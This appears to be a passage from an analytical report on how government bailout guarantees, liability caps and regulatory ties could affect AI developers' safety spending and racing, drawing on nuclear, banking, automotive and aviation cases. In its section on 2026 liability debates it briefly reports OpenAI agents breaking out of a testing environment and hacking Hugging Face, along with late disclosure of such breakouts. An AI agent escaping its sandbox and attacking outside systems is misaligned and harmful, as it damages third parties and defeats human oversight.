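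The act limits what an owner owes to outsiders, but it does not guarantee the owner's survival. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. Cleaning up the reactor cost about $1 billion. The plant's owner, General Public Utilities, came close to bankruptcy and paid no dividends for years. A reactor owner therefore has a strong reason to prevent accidents despite the cap. An AI developer may have a weaker reason, because its system could do enormous damage elsewhere without harming its own data centres.

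#### What the cap is worth

Economists have estimated the implied subsidy, meaning what owners would pay to insure the harm above the cap. Dubin and Rothwell (1990) extrapolated from the prices insurers charged for the first part of the cover and got about $22 million a year for each reactor under the rules Congress set in 1988. Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) corrected the calculation and got about $2.3 million. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated about $600,000.

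The highest of these estimates is about 36 times the lowest, because nobody has good data on the worst accidents. According to Trout, insurers in the 1970s expected a serious incident once in 400 years of reactor operation, while a government report of the time estimated once in 20,000 years. The insurers' estimate turned out to be much closer to the actual rate.

The subsidy also gives a rough idea of how much the cap weakens an owner's incentives. If a precaution would halve the chance of the worst accidents, the owner ignores a benefit worth half the subsidy, or $300,000 a year on the lowest estimate and about $11 million on the highest. An owner might still buy the precaution if the ignored benefit is $300,000, since it also protects the plant, but at $11 million the cap could easily change the decision.

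#### Why operators watched one another

Shared payments weaken an owner's reason to be careful at its own plant, but give it a reason to care about safety at other owners' plants. If an accident did $10 billion of harm, the plant's insurers would pay $500 million and reactor owners would pay the rest, at $100 million for each of the 95 reactors. The owner of the reactor that failed would pay no more per reactor than an owner with a perfect safety record.

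The nuclear industry did build a system to monitor its members. Nine months after the Three Mile Island accident, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants, rates them and compares the results in front of the companies' chief executives. In 1987 federal regulators shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after operators had slept on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that its management had failed, and top executives left the following year. Insurers reinforce this work with their own inspections and safety ratings. Trout partly credits insurers for a fall of more than 90% in critical safety incidents at American plants.

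But shared payments probably did not create INPO. In 1979 an owner could owe at most $5 million per reactor for an accident elsewhere, which was trivial next to the reactor's value. The utilities had more to fear from a second accident that would turn the public against nuclear power and lead the government to close plants that had no problems. Joseph Rees's history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), gives that fear the central role.

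AI developers could adopt the nuclear industry's shared payments more easily than its cooperation on safety. In a pool of five developers, each would pay a fifth of the shared cost, so each would have far more reason to watch the others than a nuclear utility has. However, most American utilities in 1979 had regional monopolies and lost nothing by showing a neighbour how they ran a plant, whereas AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods closely. They may also fear antitrust law, which is why Amodei asked for permission to hold some conversations about safety.

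### TEPCO after Fukushima

Japan's compensation law made a nuclear operator pay for all the harm from an accident, without a cap and even if it had not been careless, but required only ¥120 billion of insurance or other security for each site. In March 2011, a tsunami caused three meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, which the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) owned. Compensation has since passed ¥10 trillion.

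The law excused operators from liability after an exceptionally grave natural disaster, but the government refused to apply this exception. It set up a fund that gave TEPCO the money to compensate victims, which TEPCO and Japan's other nuclear operators have to repay over several decades. In 2012 the state also put ¥1 trillion into TEPCO and took just over half of the shareholder votes. The government kept TEPCO in business partly so that it could pay the victims, run the cleanup and supply electricity to Tokyo.

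By early June 2011 TEPCO's shares had lost more than 90% of their value, and the company has paid no dividend since the accident. If the AI company in the worked example were certain to be rescued from both business failure and accidents, but its owners kept only a tenth of their stake's value after an accident, it would spend $2.20 billion on safety, compared with $1.79 billion without a guarantee.

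TEPCO's lenders did much better. Within weeks of the meltdowns, Japanese banks lent the company nearly ¥2 trillion without collateral, which is hard to explain unless they expected the state to support it. The government's chief spokesman later suggested that banks forgive some of their earlier loans, but they did not. Anyone who lent to a nuclear operator afterwards had less reason to check its safety measures, such as the height of its sea wall.

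In 2008, before the accident, TEPCO's own calculations showed that a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres could reach the site, far higher than the plant could withstand. Managers asked for more research and built no new defences. TEPCO faced unlimited liability at the time, so a strict law does not guarantee care. Nobody has shown that the managers were counting on a rescue, and they may have disbelieved the calculation.

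Holding executives personally liable was also slow and uncertain, and individuals are even less able than companies to pay large damages. In 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four former TEPCO executives to pay the company about ¥13 trillion over the Fukushima accident, a sum none of them could have paid. A higher court reversed the order in 2025.

### General Motors

The rescue of General Motors separated the business from its debts to accident victims. GM filed for bankruptcy on 1 June 2009. Within six weeks a new company, which the US Treasury financed and mostly owned, bought the factories, brands and other assets worth keeping. The old company kept most of the liabilities but very little money to pay them.

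The new GM accepted injury claims from accidents after the sale, including those in cars the old company had built. It did not take on claims from earlier accidents, or claims by owners whose cars had lost value because of a defect. The old shareholders lost almost everything, so the rescue did not reward them for any carelessness, and leaving these liabilities with the old company mainly hurt the victims.

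The public did not yet know about one of those liabilities. The ignition switch in several small models, including the Chevrolet Cobalt, could slip out of position while the car was moving. This shut off the engine and disabled the airbags. A GM engineer had approved the weak switch in 2002. In 2005 the company rejected a better part that would have cost about 90 cents more per car.

The new GM did not begin its recall until February 2014. The recall eventually covered 2.6 million cars, and GM's fund for victims accepted claims for 124 deaths. The fund also paid for accidents before the 2009 sale, although GM maintained that the sale had freed it from those claims.

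In July 2016 a federal appeals court ruled that GM could not use the sale to block many of the claims over the switch. The old company had known, or should have known, about the defect, but it had not told the affected owners that the sale would extinguish their rights. The court thought the owners, if told, might have won better terms in 2009, when GM and the Treasury were desperate to close the deal quickly. A company that hides a danger before a rescue may therefore lose the protection the rescue gives it.

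The case cannot show that the rescue made GM careless, because the company chose the switch seven years before the sale. Its managers might already have believed that Washington would never let GM fail, but there is no evidence that this affected the decision. Lack of money is not a convincing explanation either, since better switches for all 2.6 million cars would have cost about $2.3 million. An internal investigation found that engineers had treated the stalling as an inconvenience to customers because they did not realise that it disabled the airbags. The AI accidents that people fear could easily begin with a similar mistake.

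The years from 2009 to 2014 are more informative. New owners, new money and a new legal identity did not make GM find or fix the defect any sooner. It came to light largely because the parents of Brooke Melton, who died in her Cobalt in Georgia in 2010, sued the company. An engineer working for them discovered that GM had quietly changed the switch in later cars. Her accident happened after the sale, so the new company had agreed to accept claims like theirs. If the rescue had blocked those claims as well, the defect might have stayed hidden for longer.

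A government could rescue an AI developer in the same way, by financing a new company that buys the models, chips and staff contracts but leaves the legal claims with the old one. That would be quick, and politicians could truthfully say that the old shareholders had lost everything. But people later harmed by an undiscovered flaw in the old models would have nobody to sue unless the new company had to accept their claims.

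### Charity hazard in AI

People who expect disaster relief may buy less insurance, an effect economists call charity hazard. In a study of American flood insurance, Kousky, Michel-Kerjan and Raschky (2018) found that larger relief grants led homeowners to buy smaller policies but not to give up insurance altogether. Trout applies the term to companies that can expect a bailout or subsidy to limit their losses.

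Charity hazard can weaken an AI developer's care only if its managers expect help after an accident they caused, and if that help leaves the people who set the safety budget better off than they would be without it. TEPCO's shareholders and GM's old shareholders gained little or nothing from the rescues, so neither case gives a developer's founders much reason to expect a benefit. But a founder who kept her job, or held shares in the new company, would benefit from a rescue.

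Public anger makes a rescue less likely. Trout warns of an "AI Three Mile Island", an accident at one company that damages the whole industry, as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl damaged nuclear power for a generation. If voters want the industry shut down, a government will struggle to spend public money on the company responsible. A developer that fears a backlash therefore has less reason to count on a bailout.

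Suppose the company in the worked example believes there is a 50% chance that an accident would cause a backlash strong enough to rule out any help. If help is 80% likely otherwise, the overall chance of rescue after an accident is 40%. That is low enough that a guarantee no longer reduces safety spending, even if it makes rescue from business failure certain.

Fukushima shows the limits of this argument. The public was furious with TEPCO, and Japan shut down all its reactors for long periods, yet the state still rescued the company because it needed the services TEPCO provided. If an army or a health service depended on a developer's models, a government could face the same choice. It might punish the owners, replace the managers and keep the models running. Backlash would then make the terms of the rescue harsher but would not prevent it.

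### What Washington said about liability in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of their testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The incident dominated the American debate, though it was small compared with Fukushima. Pringle reports that Treasury Secretary Bessent blamed "OpenAI management", not the AI. Bessent said the companies were warning of a 10% chance of destroying the world while asking for a "liability shield", which he called "good business for them, bad business for the American people".

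Bessent refused an indemnity, which does not rule out a rescue. A government can make a developer pay every claim and still lend it the money to stay open, as Japan did. Liability is weakest in the case he described, because nobody would be left to sue after human extinction. His threat is more credible for harms on the scale of NotPetya.

American law is unsettled on who is liable when an AI agent causes harm. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House wants lawsuits instead of new rules to keep AI safe, but that experts say existing law may not cover agents that act on their own. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a debate over whether to use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the powers of the Federal Trade Commission or a new federal law. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American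 law against hacking, is mostly aimed at people who knowingly break into computers, so a developer could reply that its agent had acted against the developer's wishes.

Several companies may also share the blame for one attack. Legal experts cited in *AI cyberattacks stir business leaders on who should shoulder the costs* (2026) say victims could sue the developer of the agent, the business that deployed it or the company whose defences failed. At the conference it covers, the head of Kraft Heinz wanted the makers of AI models to take much more responsibility. Google's infrastructure chief compared the question to whether computer manufacturers should be liable for what people do with their machines. If courts accepted his comparison, developers would have little to fear from lawsuits even without a shield.

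#### The advice of 12 November

On 12 November the White House's AI task force discussed easing the legal consequences of cyberattacks, and accounts of the meeting disagree about who would benefit. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* cites a spokesperson's statement that officials discussed ways for operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, to report attacks and weaknesses without fear of legal consequences.

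Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* likewise describes relief for the companies under attack. The task force encouraged regulators not to take enforcement action against companies whose defences AI had overwhelmed. Geller quotes its reference to organisations that "only a short time ago had reasonable protections in place", which plainly means the targets of attacks.

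Other reports include AI developers among the beneficiaries. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني* relays a Bloomberg report, which cites an unnamed official, that the task force asked agencies to limit liability for cyber incidents for 12 months, and perhaps longer, to encourage AI companies to report serious ones. Marchive (2026), in *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix*, goes further and describes leniency for AI companies whose own models carry out attacks.

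Geller's account deserves the most weight because it quotes the task force directly and fits the spokesperson's statement. If it is right, the advice does not contradict Bessent, because sparing a hospital a fine after an AI agent breaks into its records gives the agent's developer no relief. The advice could even direct more attention to the developer.

If Marchive is right, the task force reduced the penalty for the accidents that safety spending is meant to prevent. The effect would still be much smaller than an indemnity's. All four accounts concern how government agencies treat companies, and none describes public money for damages or a ban on private lawsuits.

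A limited promise of leniency may also improve safety if a company has to report an incident to get it. In American aviation, pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential programme run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection does not cover accidents or crimes. CNA notes that AI companies often disclosed their agents' breakouts weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. A month earlier, the task force had threatened developers with unspecified consequences if they did not report and fix incidents, according to Shorouk News.

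#### Proposals in Congress

Congress, where Democrats won both houses in the November elections, could still provide the liability shield that Bessent refused. Some senators have proposed limiting the liability of major technology firms and the power of states to act against them. *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*, by the privacy group EPIC, opposes that proposal. Other groups want liability to be clearer. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that a business leaders' group has called for AI liability rules and mandatory incident reporting.

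Trout favours no-fault liability for catastrophes, so that courts would not have to decide whether a developer was negligent. He points to American workplaces, where injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, after the law made employers responsible for injuries. Technology and working practices also changed greatly in those years, so the law accounts for only part of the fall.

Shavell's analysis implies that the proposed no-fault liability, as a form of strict liability, would do little about the largest accidents unless developers also had to carry insurance or set money aside. Trout does suggest compulsory insurance if the industry fails to organise its own.

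## Effects on rivals that have no guarantee

A guarantee for one developer may also lead its rivals to take more risk, even though nobody has promised to save them. Suppose lenders charge a guaranteed developer 5% a year and its rival 8%. On $100 billion of debt, the guaranteed developer saves $3 billion a year, which it can spend on chips, researchers or lower prices. The rival has to match this or lose customers. Either way, the value of its future profits falls, so its owners have less to lose from an accident.

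### The evidence from banks

Hakenes and Schnabel (2010), in *Banks without parachutes*, worked out this chain for banks that compete for deposits. Depositors accept less interest from a protected bank because the state may repay them if it fails. The protected bank takes in more deposits, and its extra demand for deposits pushes up the interest rate every bank has to pay. Its rivals' margins shrink, so they look for higher returns in riskier investments. Their depositors then demand more interest to cover the extra risk, which shrinks the margins again. Some rivals may close before the market settles.

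AI developers compete for chips, electricity and researchers. A developer with a guarantee may undercut its rivals' prices and, by ordering more chips, also raise the price of chips for everyone else.

In the 2004 working paper version of the model, the guarantee's effect on the protected bank's own risk-taking depends on whether depositors can see how risky a bank's investments are before they set their terms. If they cannot, the guarantee mainly makes the bank more profitable, and the bank usually takes less risk. If they can, the guarantee gives them less reason to demand better terms for risk, and the bank takes more of it. The bank's rivals take more risk in both cases.

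Gropp, Hakenes and Schnabel (2011), in *Competition, Risk-shifting, and Public Bail-out Policies*, tested the theory on banks. Gropp also co-wrote the study of German savings banks described earlier. The 2010 working paper covers more than 5,000 banks in 30 OECD countries in 2003. It derives probabilities of rescue from the credit rating agency Fitch's opinions on how likely banks were to receive outside support. It treats publicly owned banks as certain to be rescued and private banks too small for a rating as certain not to be. For each bank, the paper adds up the market shares of its competitors, weighted by their chances of rescue. This protected share was 61% for the average bank but zero in New Zealand.

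When the protected share was 10 percentage points higher, a bank's problem loans were higher by 0.56 percentage points of its assets, which is a large difference given the average of 2.82%. Banks' own capital, which absorbs losses, was lower by 1.1 percentage points of assets. Their interest margins were also 0.19 to 0.34 points lower, against an average of 2.7, which fits the theory that rivals take more risk because they earn less.

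Private banks that were likely to be rescued took less risk than other banks on all five of the paper's measures. Publicly owned banks had more problem loans and riskier assets, though they also had more capital. Gropp and colleagues suggest that public banks care less about protecting their future profits. They conclude that the main harm from a guarantee may be the risk it causes at other banks.

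This conflicts with Dam and Koetter's finding that German banks got into more trouble when they were more likely to be rescued, and Dam and Koetter's method is better at separating cause from effect. The OECD data cover only one year, and governments may promise more support where banks are fragile. When Gropp and colleagues compared only banks within the same country, the effect on problem loans and risky assets remained, but the effects on capital and liquidity were no longer statistically significant. Those remaining effects came mainly from a few countries with very concentrated banking, such as Finland and the Netherlands.

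The German reform of 2001 also fits the theory poorly. If guarantees make rivals take more risk, the savings banks' competitors should have become safer once the guarantee was being phased out, but they became riskier. This may be only because they lent to borrowers that the savings banks had turned away, but the case is still a reason to be cautious about the competitor effect.

#### The effect on two AI developers

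The earlier worked example shows how a guarantee could make one developer safer and the industry more dangerous. Suppose two companies like the one in that example compete, and the state guarantees that it will rescue one of them if its business fails. That company's chance of a ruinous accident falls from 1.7% to 1.0%.

Suppose the stronger competition cuts the rival's value from $100 billion to $60 billion and raises its chance of business failure from 40% to 50%. The rival's owners then have $30 billion to lose in an accident instead of $60 billion, so they cut safety spending from $1.79 billion to $1.10 billion. The rival's chance of an accident doubles to 3.3%, and the chance that at least one of the companies has an accident rises from 3.3% to 4.3%.

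The guarantee makes this pair more dangerous overall if the amount the rival's owners could lose falls below about $43 billion. With three unprotected rivals, the threshold is about $53 billion, only 12% below the original amount. Nobody has measured how much a guarantee for one AI developer would reduce the value of the others. The reduction would probably be small at a company like Google, which can pay for AI out of its advertising profits.

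Rivals could instead become safer if a guaranteed developer does more safety research and publishes it, because they could use the results without paying for the research. Trout notes that a developer's safety research often benefits its competitors, which gives each company a reason to do too little of it. The benefit to rivals would come from methods they can copy, such as a better test for deception, and not from precautions that each developer has to take itself, such as delaying a release.

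### The race to be first

The bank models assume that companies want to stay in business and earn profits. AI developers may also believe that the first to build a very powerful system will win far more than the rest, which would give them a reason to hurry however secure their future is.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) contains the best-known model of such a race. Each of n teams has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The project then succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in a disaster for everyone. A team gets 1 if its own project succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds. The number e, which the paper calls enmity, measures how bad it is to lose.

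Suppose no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth e·s more than losing. But each team wins with probability 1/n anyway, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

s = μ / (e·n)

If this comes to more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. With μ set to 1, the chance of disaster is as follows.

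| Number of teams | Losing is as bad as a disaster (e = 1) | Losing is half as bad (e = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 3 | 67% | 33% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% |

If every team knows every other team's skill, the leader's safety level depends on its lead over the second team. When e is 1, cutting that lead from 0.6 to 0.3 lowers the leader's safety level from 0.6 to 0.3. More teams usually make the race more dangerous, except when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a lot. In that case, only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others.

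#### What a guarantee changes

Armstrong and colleagues did not include bankruptcy, but a guarantee could enter their model in three places.

A promise of survival could make losing less painful, which lowers e. This helps a great deal if a surviving loser is worth a large fraction of the winner's prize, as the right-hand column of the table shows. But if the prize is worth $10 trillion and a surviving loser is worth $100 billion, the promise lowers e only from 1 to 0.99. With five teams, the chance of disaster then falls from 80% to 79.8%.

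A guarantee could also keep in the race a team that would otherwise have run out of money, which raises the number of teams, n. If n rises from two to three as a result, the guarantee would have to lower e from 1 to 0.67 to leave the danger unchanged.

Cheaper funding could also change which developer leads and by how much. If the guarantee goes to the leader, its lead grows and it can invest more in safety. If the guarantee goes to the second team and halves a lead of 0.6, the model's chance of disaster rises from 40% to 70%. On this model, the worst company to guarantee is a national champion that is trying to catch up.

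Aircraft making is a rough parallel. In 2011, few people thought the US government would let Boeing disappear, but the company could still lose market share to Airbus, which was winning large orders for a more fuel-efficient version of its A320. Boeing responded quickly by updating an old design, the 737. Two of the new planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and congressional investigators named the pressure to compete with Airbus among the causes.

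#### Newer models of the race

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the period between an AI that automates machine learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing developers get through it in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Both figures are inputs taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If one rule bound all three developers and set the pace that was best for them jointly, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 4.1%. Gan presents these numbers as an illustration.

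In this model, devoting more computing power to safety reduces the chance of catastrophe much less than slowing down does. If every developer raised that share from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would still be 53.6%. Even if a guarantee persuaded developers to make that increase, most of the danger would therefore remain. One developer slowing down alone also achieves little, because its rivals only partly match the slowdown.

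Gan attributes most of the speed to the contest for commercial leadership, but the model leaves out bankruptcy. At the racing pace, another month of delay would reduce the total hazard by 0.083, or 8.3% in the paper's terms, so developers who refuse to wait must have strong reasons to hurry. Ordinary impatience adds 0.25% a month, which triples to 0.75% because each of the three developers takes account of only a third of the danger it adds. In the model, the rest comes from the contest.

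Suppose each developer also has a 40% chance of running out of money during those 18 months, and no longer faces that risk once it finishes. The risk is about 2.8% a month and works like additional impatience. Multiplied by three, it comes to 8.5%, which would explain the racing pace without any contest. A guaranteed rescue would then remove most of the reason to hurry. But if the chance of running out of money is only 5%, the multiplied figure is 0.9%, and a guarantee would barely slow the race. This extension is rough, but in it the effect of a guarantee depends heavily on how close developers are to failure.

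Other recent models differ on what could stop a race:

- In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms develop AI while safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate. Firms that are level with each other both pause if they are only slightly beyond what is safe, but race if they are far beyond it. A guarantee that paid for a burst of speed could push them past the point where they would still have paused.
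- *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is bleaker. A catastrophe hits the winner and the loser alike, so a developer cannot escape it by holding back, and it releases its system early however large the catastrophe might be. A promise that the company will survive gives it no reason to wait.
- *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game in which unsafe work moves a company ahead faster but builds up a risk of a private setback, which only the winner faces. An accident rescue would be especially harmful here, because the setback is the only cost of unsafe work.

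### What developers say about competition

Anthropic's rules have moved towards the logic of these models. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out what safeguards the company should have as its AI models become more dangerous, and in earlier versions the company pledged to pause development if those safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the unconditional pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

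Anthropic's condition for pausing resembles the leader's position in the race where all developers know each other's skill, because the leader's caution there depends on its lead. Help for a rival could therefore directly reduce Anthropic's safety precautions. If a state guarantee let a competitor catch up, the condition would no longer hold, even though Anthropic's own finances had not changed.

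In October 2026 Anthropic filed a prospectus for its share offering. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, an industry writer's close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the company will not slow frontier AI development on its own. It will accept outside evaluators, but wants any slowdown to apply to the whole industry. Mowshowitz also reports a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless its AI systems help build their successors.

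The company's finances give only limited support to the inference from these statements that pressure to survive is holding safety back and that a guarantee would relieve it. Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion and says that it took in more than it spent in the first half of 2026, so it is not about to close. It could still get into trouble if its revenue stopped growing, because it has committed itself to roughly $800 billion of computing. But a survival guarantee addresses only the fear of going bankrupt, which is different from the fear of losing to rivals.

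Anthropic's owners are also unusually well placed to choose caution. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of the people it affects and a stated public purpose. The founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and a trust with no financial stake can generally choose most of the board. If Anthropic slowed down, outside investors could sell their shares but could not easily force it to speed up.

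Companies also have reasons to exaggerate competitive pressure. A developer that says "We cannot stop alone" gives itself an excuse to continue and passes the responsibility to governments. It can also use the claim to request favours, such as permission to coordinate with rivals. In a prospectus, companies list everything that might go wrong, partly to protect themselves if shareholders sue, so a sentence there about losing to rivals is weak evidence of what the managers fear.

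The claim may still be true. Gan reaches much the same conclusion about unilateral slowdowns without relying on company statements, although the model assumes that developers are racing for a prize. Some developers paused parts of their work in 2026, so competition does not rule out every delay. The statements are good evidence that Anthropic cares about its position relative to other developers, but they do little to show that a guarantee of survival would change what it does.

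### Guarantees by rival states

Governments could face the same problem as the companies. If the United States guaranteed its developers, Chinese developers would be the unprotected rivals, with thinner margins and less to lose. The Chinese government could protect them with a guarantee of its own, and American developers would lose part of their advantage. The United States and the European Union fought a dispute of this kind over aid to Boeing and Airbus at the World Trade Organization from 2004 until a truce in 2021, and both companies stayed in business throughout.

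For AI, the main danger of matching guarantees is that they keep more developers in the race. Suppose five developers are competing and two would run out of money without state help. In the simplest version of Armstrong and colleagues' model, where losing the race is as bad for a developer as a disaster, keeping all five instead of three raises the chance of disaster from 67% to 80%. Gan likewise finds that adding developers gives each developer more reason to race. Each may put a smaller share of its computing power into research, but the total risk rises in the cases the paper calculates.

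Governments could avoid some of these effects by supporting fewer companies. South Korea's elimination programme may end with fewer serious contenders than it started with. China's city and national funds seem more likely to keep many developers going. No known study has compared the safety of AI developers under the two approaches.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that each decide whether to race towards an AI far more capable than people or to pause, and argues that self-interest could lead both to a moratorium. Their choices depend on how far apart they are, how large an advantage the winner would gain and how harmful a catastrophe would be. A survival guarantee does not make a catastrophe less harmful, but it can narrow the gap between the states if it helps the one that is behind. Both might then think they could win.

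Racing also leaves less time for safety research. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a simple model in which a developer is safe only while its systems are less capable than the most advanced ones it knows how to control. Faster development gives researchers less time to study systems at each level of capability before more capable ones replace them. National guarantees that fund faster development on both sides would shorten this time, even if every guaranteed company hired more safety staff.

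The best argument for guarantees between rivals is that they could make a joint slowdown easier to accept. A developer with $800 billion of computing commitments might not survive two years without a new model to sell, and a government that depended on that developer would hesitate to sign an agreement that could ruin it. If each government promised to keep its developers solvent during an agreed pause, both would have less to fear from signing. The promise would have to end if the developer broke the pause, because otherwise the government would be funding the race.

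## When the state is both backer and regulator

A government that guarantees a developer's survival may also have to fine it, delay its products or order it to stop. In the model used so far, a company that neglected safety suffered for it only if there was an accident. Inspectors can penalize it much earlier, and a company that expects strict inspections will spend more on safety even if its owners have little to lose in an accident.

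State backing could weaken those inspections. If a government owns part of a company, it loses money when a regulator stops one of the company's products, and officials who have praised the company as a national success are embarrassed. But an accident would also lose the government money and damage its prestige. A state backer can attach conditions to its help and ask to see internal records, so it might demand more safety than an ordinary regulator could. However, the losses and embarrassment from a restriction come immediately, while the accident it prevents might have happened only after the politicians responsible had left office, or never.

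### Public power plants and water utilities

American environmental law applies the same rules to publicly and privately owned facilities. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) uses this to compare how often each kind broke the rules and what happened when it did. The data cover more than 3,000 power plants and 1,000 hospitals from 2000 to 2011, and more than 4,200 water utilities from 2010 to 2013, according to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015).

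| | Violations at public facilities, compared with similar private ones | Penalties for public violators, compared with private ones |
|---|---|---|
| Power plants and hospitals (Clean Air Act) | 9% more likely to be out of compliance, 20% more likely to commit a high-priority violation | 1% less likely to receive a punitive sanction, 20% less likely to pay a fine |
| Water utilities (Safe Drinking Water Act) | 14% more health violations, 29% more likely to commit a monitoring violation | 3% less likely to face formal enforcement |

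Regulators took action against public violators almost as often as against private ones, but were noticeably less willing to fine the public ones. Teodoro and Konisky (2015), in *Environmental Regulation*, explain that a fine on a public body falls on the same public that the regulator serves. A regulator also cannot credibly threaten to close a public body that is the only supplier of an essential service. For example, the Environmental Protection Agency could not realistically shut down the US Navy for polluting. In a summary for the LSE, they add that regulators may rely on a public agency's services, sympathise with its managers as fellow public servants, and expect it to win on appeal.

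Lenient enforcement does not explain all the extra violations. A public utility often needs political approval to raise prices to pay for repairs, and its customers can vote against the increase. Public utilities also have no shareholders and rarely face closure, and the comparison cannot separate the effects of these differences. Konisky warned against treating the results as a simple case for privatisation.

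An AI developer with a small state shareholder would still seek profits and could raise money without asking voters. For AI, the government's reliance on the services it regulates seems more relevant than state ownership. If a tax office or an army depends on one developer's models, the government will find it hard to order those models taken offline, whether or not it owns any shares.

### Political connections and worker deaths

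Fisman and Wang (2015), in *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections*, followed about 275 listed Chinese companies in mining, chemicals, metals and construction from 2008 to 2013. They counted a company as connected if one of its top executives had been mayor or vice-mayor of its home city, or a provincial or central official of at least that rank. Connected companies had 0.084 deaths a year per 1,000 employees, compared with 0.024 at the others. Adjusted for size, industry and province, the death rate at connected companies was still two to three times as high. The pattern also held within individual companies as connected executives came and went.

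Connected companies apparently faced less scrutiny, but only in years without deaths. Fisman and Wang studied companies that were connected in some years and not in others. In years without deaths, newspapers reported major safety violations in 4.6% of cases when a company had no connected executive and in none when it had one. This difference rests on very few reports and could be due to chance. The difference in pollution fines was clearer, with a rate of 17% in unconnected years and 7% in connected ones. In years with deaths, newspapers reported safety violations in about 16% of cases, whether or not the company was connected.

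A fatal accident also hurt connected companies more. Over the next 30 trading days, their shares fell by about 8% relative to those of unconnected companies. Many also lost their connected executive, though 19 of the 26 who left went on to senior jobs at other companies. Unlike a rescue after an accident, these connections benefited owners only while nothing went wrong. The companies could still become more dangerous, because nobody made them pay for precautions before an accident happened.

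Fisman and Wang's results did not change when they adjusted for state ownership, so the effect came from executives' personal standing with officials. If the same is true in AI, a developer's friendships in government could weaken enforcement more than a formal state shareholding would.

#### When inspections stop

Fisman and Wang explain their findings with a model of a safety inspector. Inspecting a company places a burden a on the inspector, which is larger if the company has powerful friends. An accident harms the inspector's career prospects by D. A company that neglects safety has a chance p of an accident in each of two periods, unless an accident in the first period forces it to comply in the second. Its chance of an accident at some point is therefore p + (1 − p)·p, or p(2 − p).

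The inspector has no reason to inspect if companies hardly ever neglect safety, and companies have no reason to comply if the inspector never comes. The two balance when companies neglect safety with probability

r = a / (p(2 − p)·D)

Suppose p is 10% and D is 100, so that an uninspected company that neglects safety causes the inspector an average loss of 19. If an inspection costs 5, companies neglect safety 26% of the time. If a company's powerful friends raise that cost to 25, inspecting is never worth it, and every connected company neglects safety. A moderate increase in political cost can therefore end inspections.

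In the model, officials' concern for their careers can also restore enforcement. If D doubles to 200, neglect falls from 26% to 13% at ordinary companies and from 100% to 66% at connected ones. Several Chinese provinces tried something similar by refusing to promote officials who missed safety targets. Deaths fell afterwards, mainly at connected companies. But those companies also began to receive fewer pollution fines, and Fisman and Wang suspect the companies had started using their influence to avoid environmental rules instead. The provinces chose whether to adopt the policy, so the evidence is only suggestive.

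In these terms, a state stake in an AI developer raises *a*. Continued enforcement may depend on whether a named official would lose their job after an accident.

### Boeing

Boeing had no formal guarantee of survival, and the US government owned no shares in it. Any guarantee it had was implicit and came from its position as the only American maker of large passenger jets, one of the biggest military suppliers and a leading exporter.

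The FAA does not have enough staff to check every part of a new aircraft, so it lets some of a manufacturer's employees approve work on its behalf. In 2009 Boeing began choosing and managing these employees itself. In a 2016 company survey that congressional investigators later obtained, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure.

The 737 MAX had software that could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Boeing made the software more powerful late in development, and key FAA officials did not learn of the change. The agency also delegated much of the approval work back to Boeing. In October 2018 Congress passed a law that expanded such delegation, and the first of the plane's two crashes happened 24 days later.

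After that crash, the FAA estimated that the planes could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over their lifetime without a fix, but it let them keep flying while Boeing worked on one. After the second crash, in March 2019, the United States grounded the planes two days after China and later than most other countries.

The FAA delegates checks to other manufacturers too, so Boeing's importance does not explain all of this. The agency delegates to save money and speed up approvals, and Congress had encouraged the practice under both parties. The case is good evidence of what can happen when a regulator depends on a company's own staff, but much weaker evidence that the regulator was lenient because the company was too important to fail.

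#### The prosecutions

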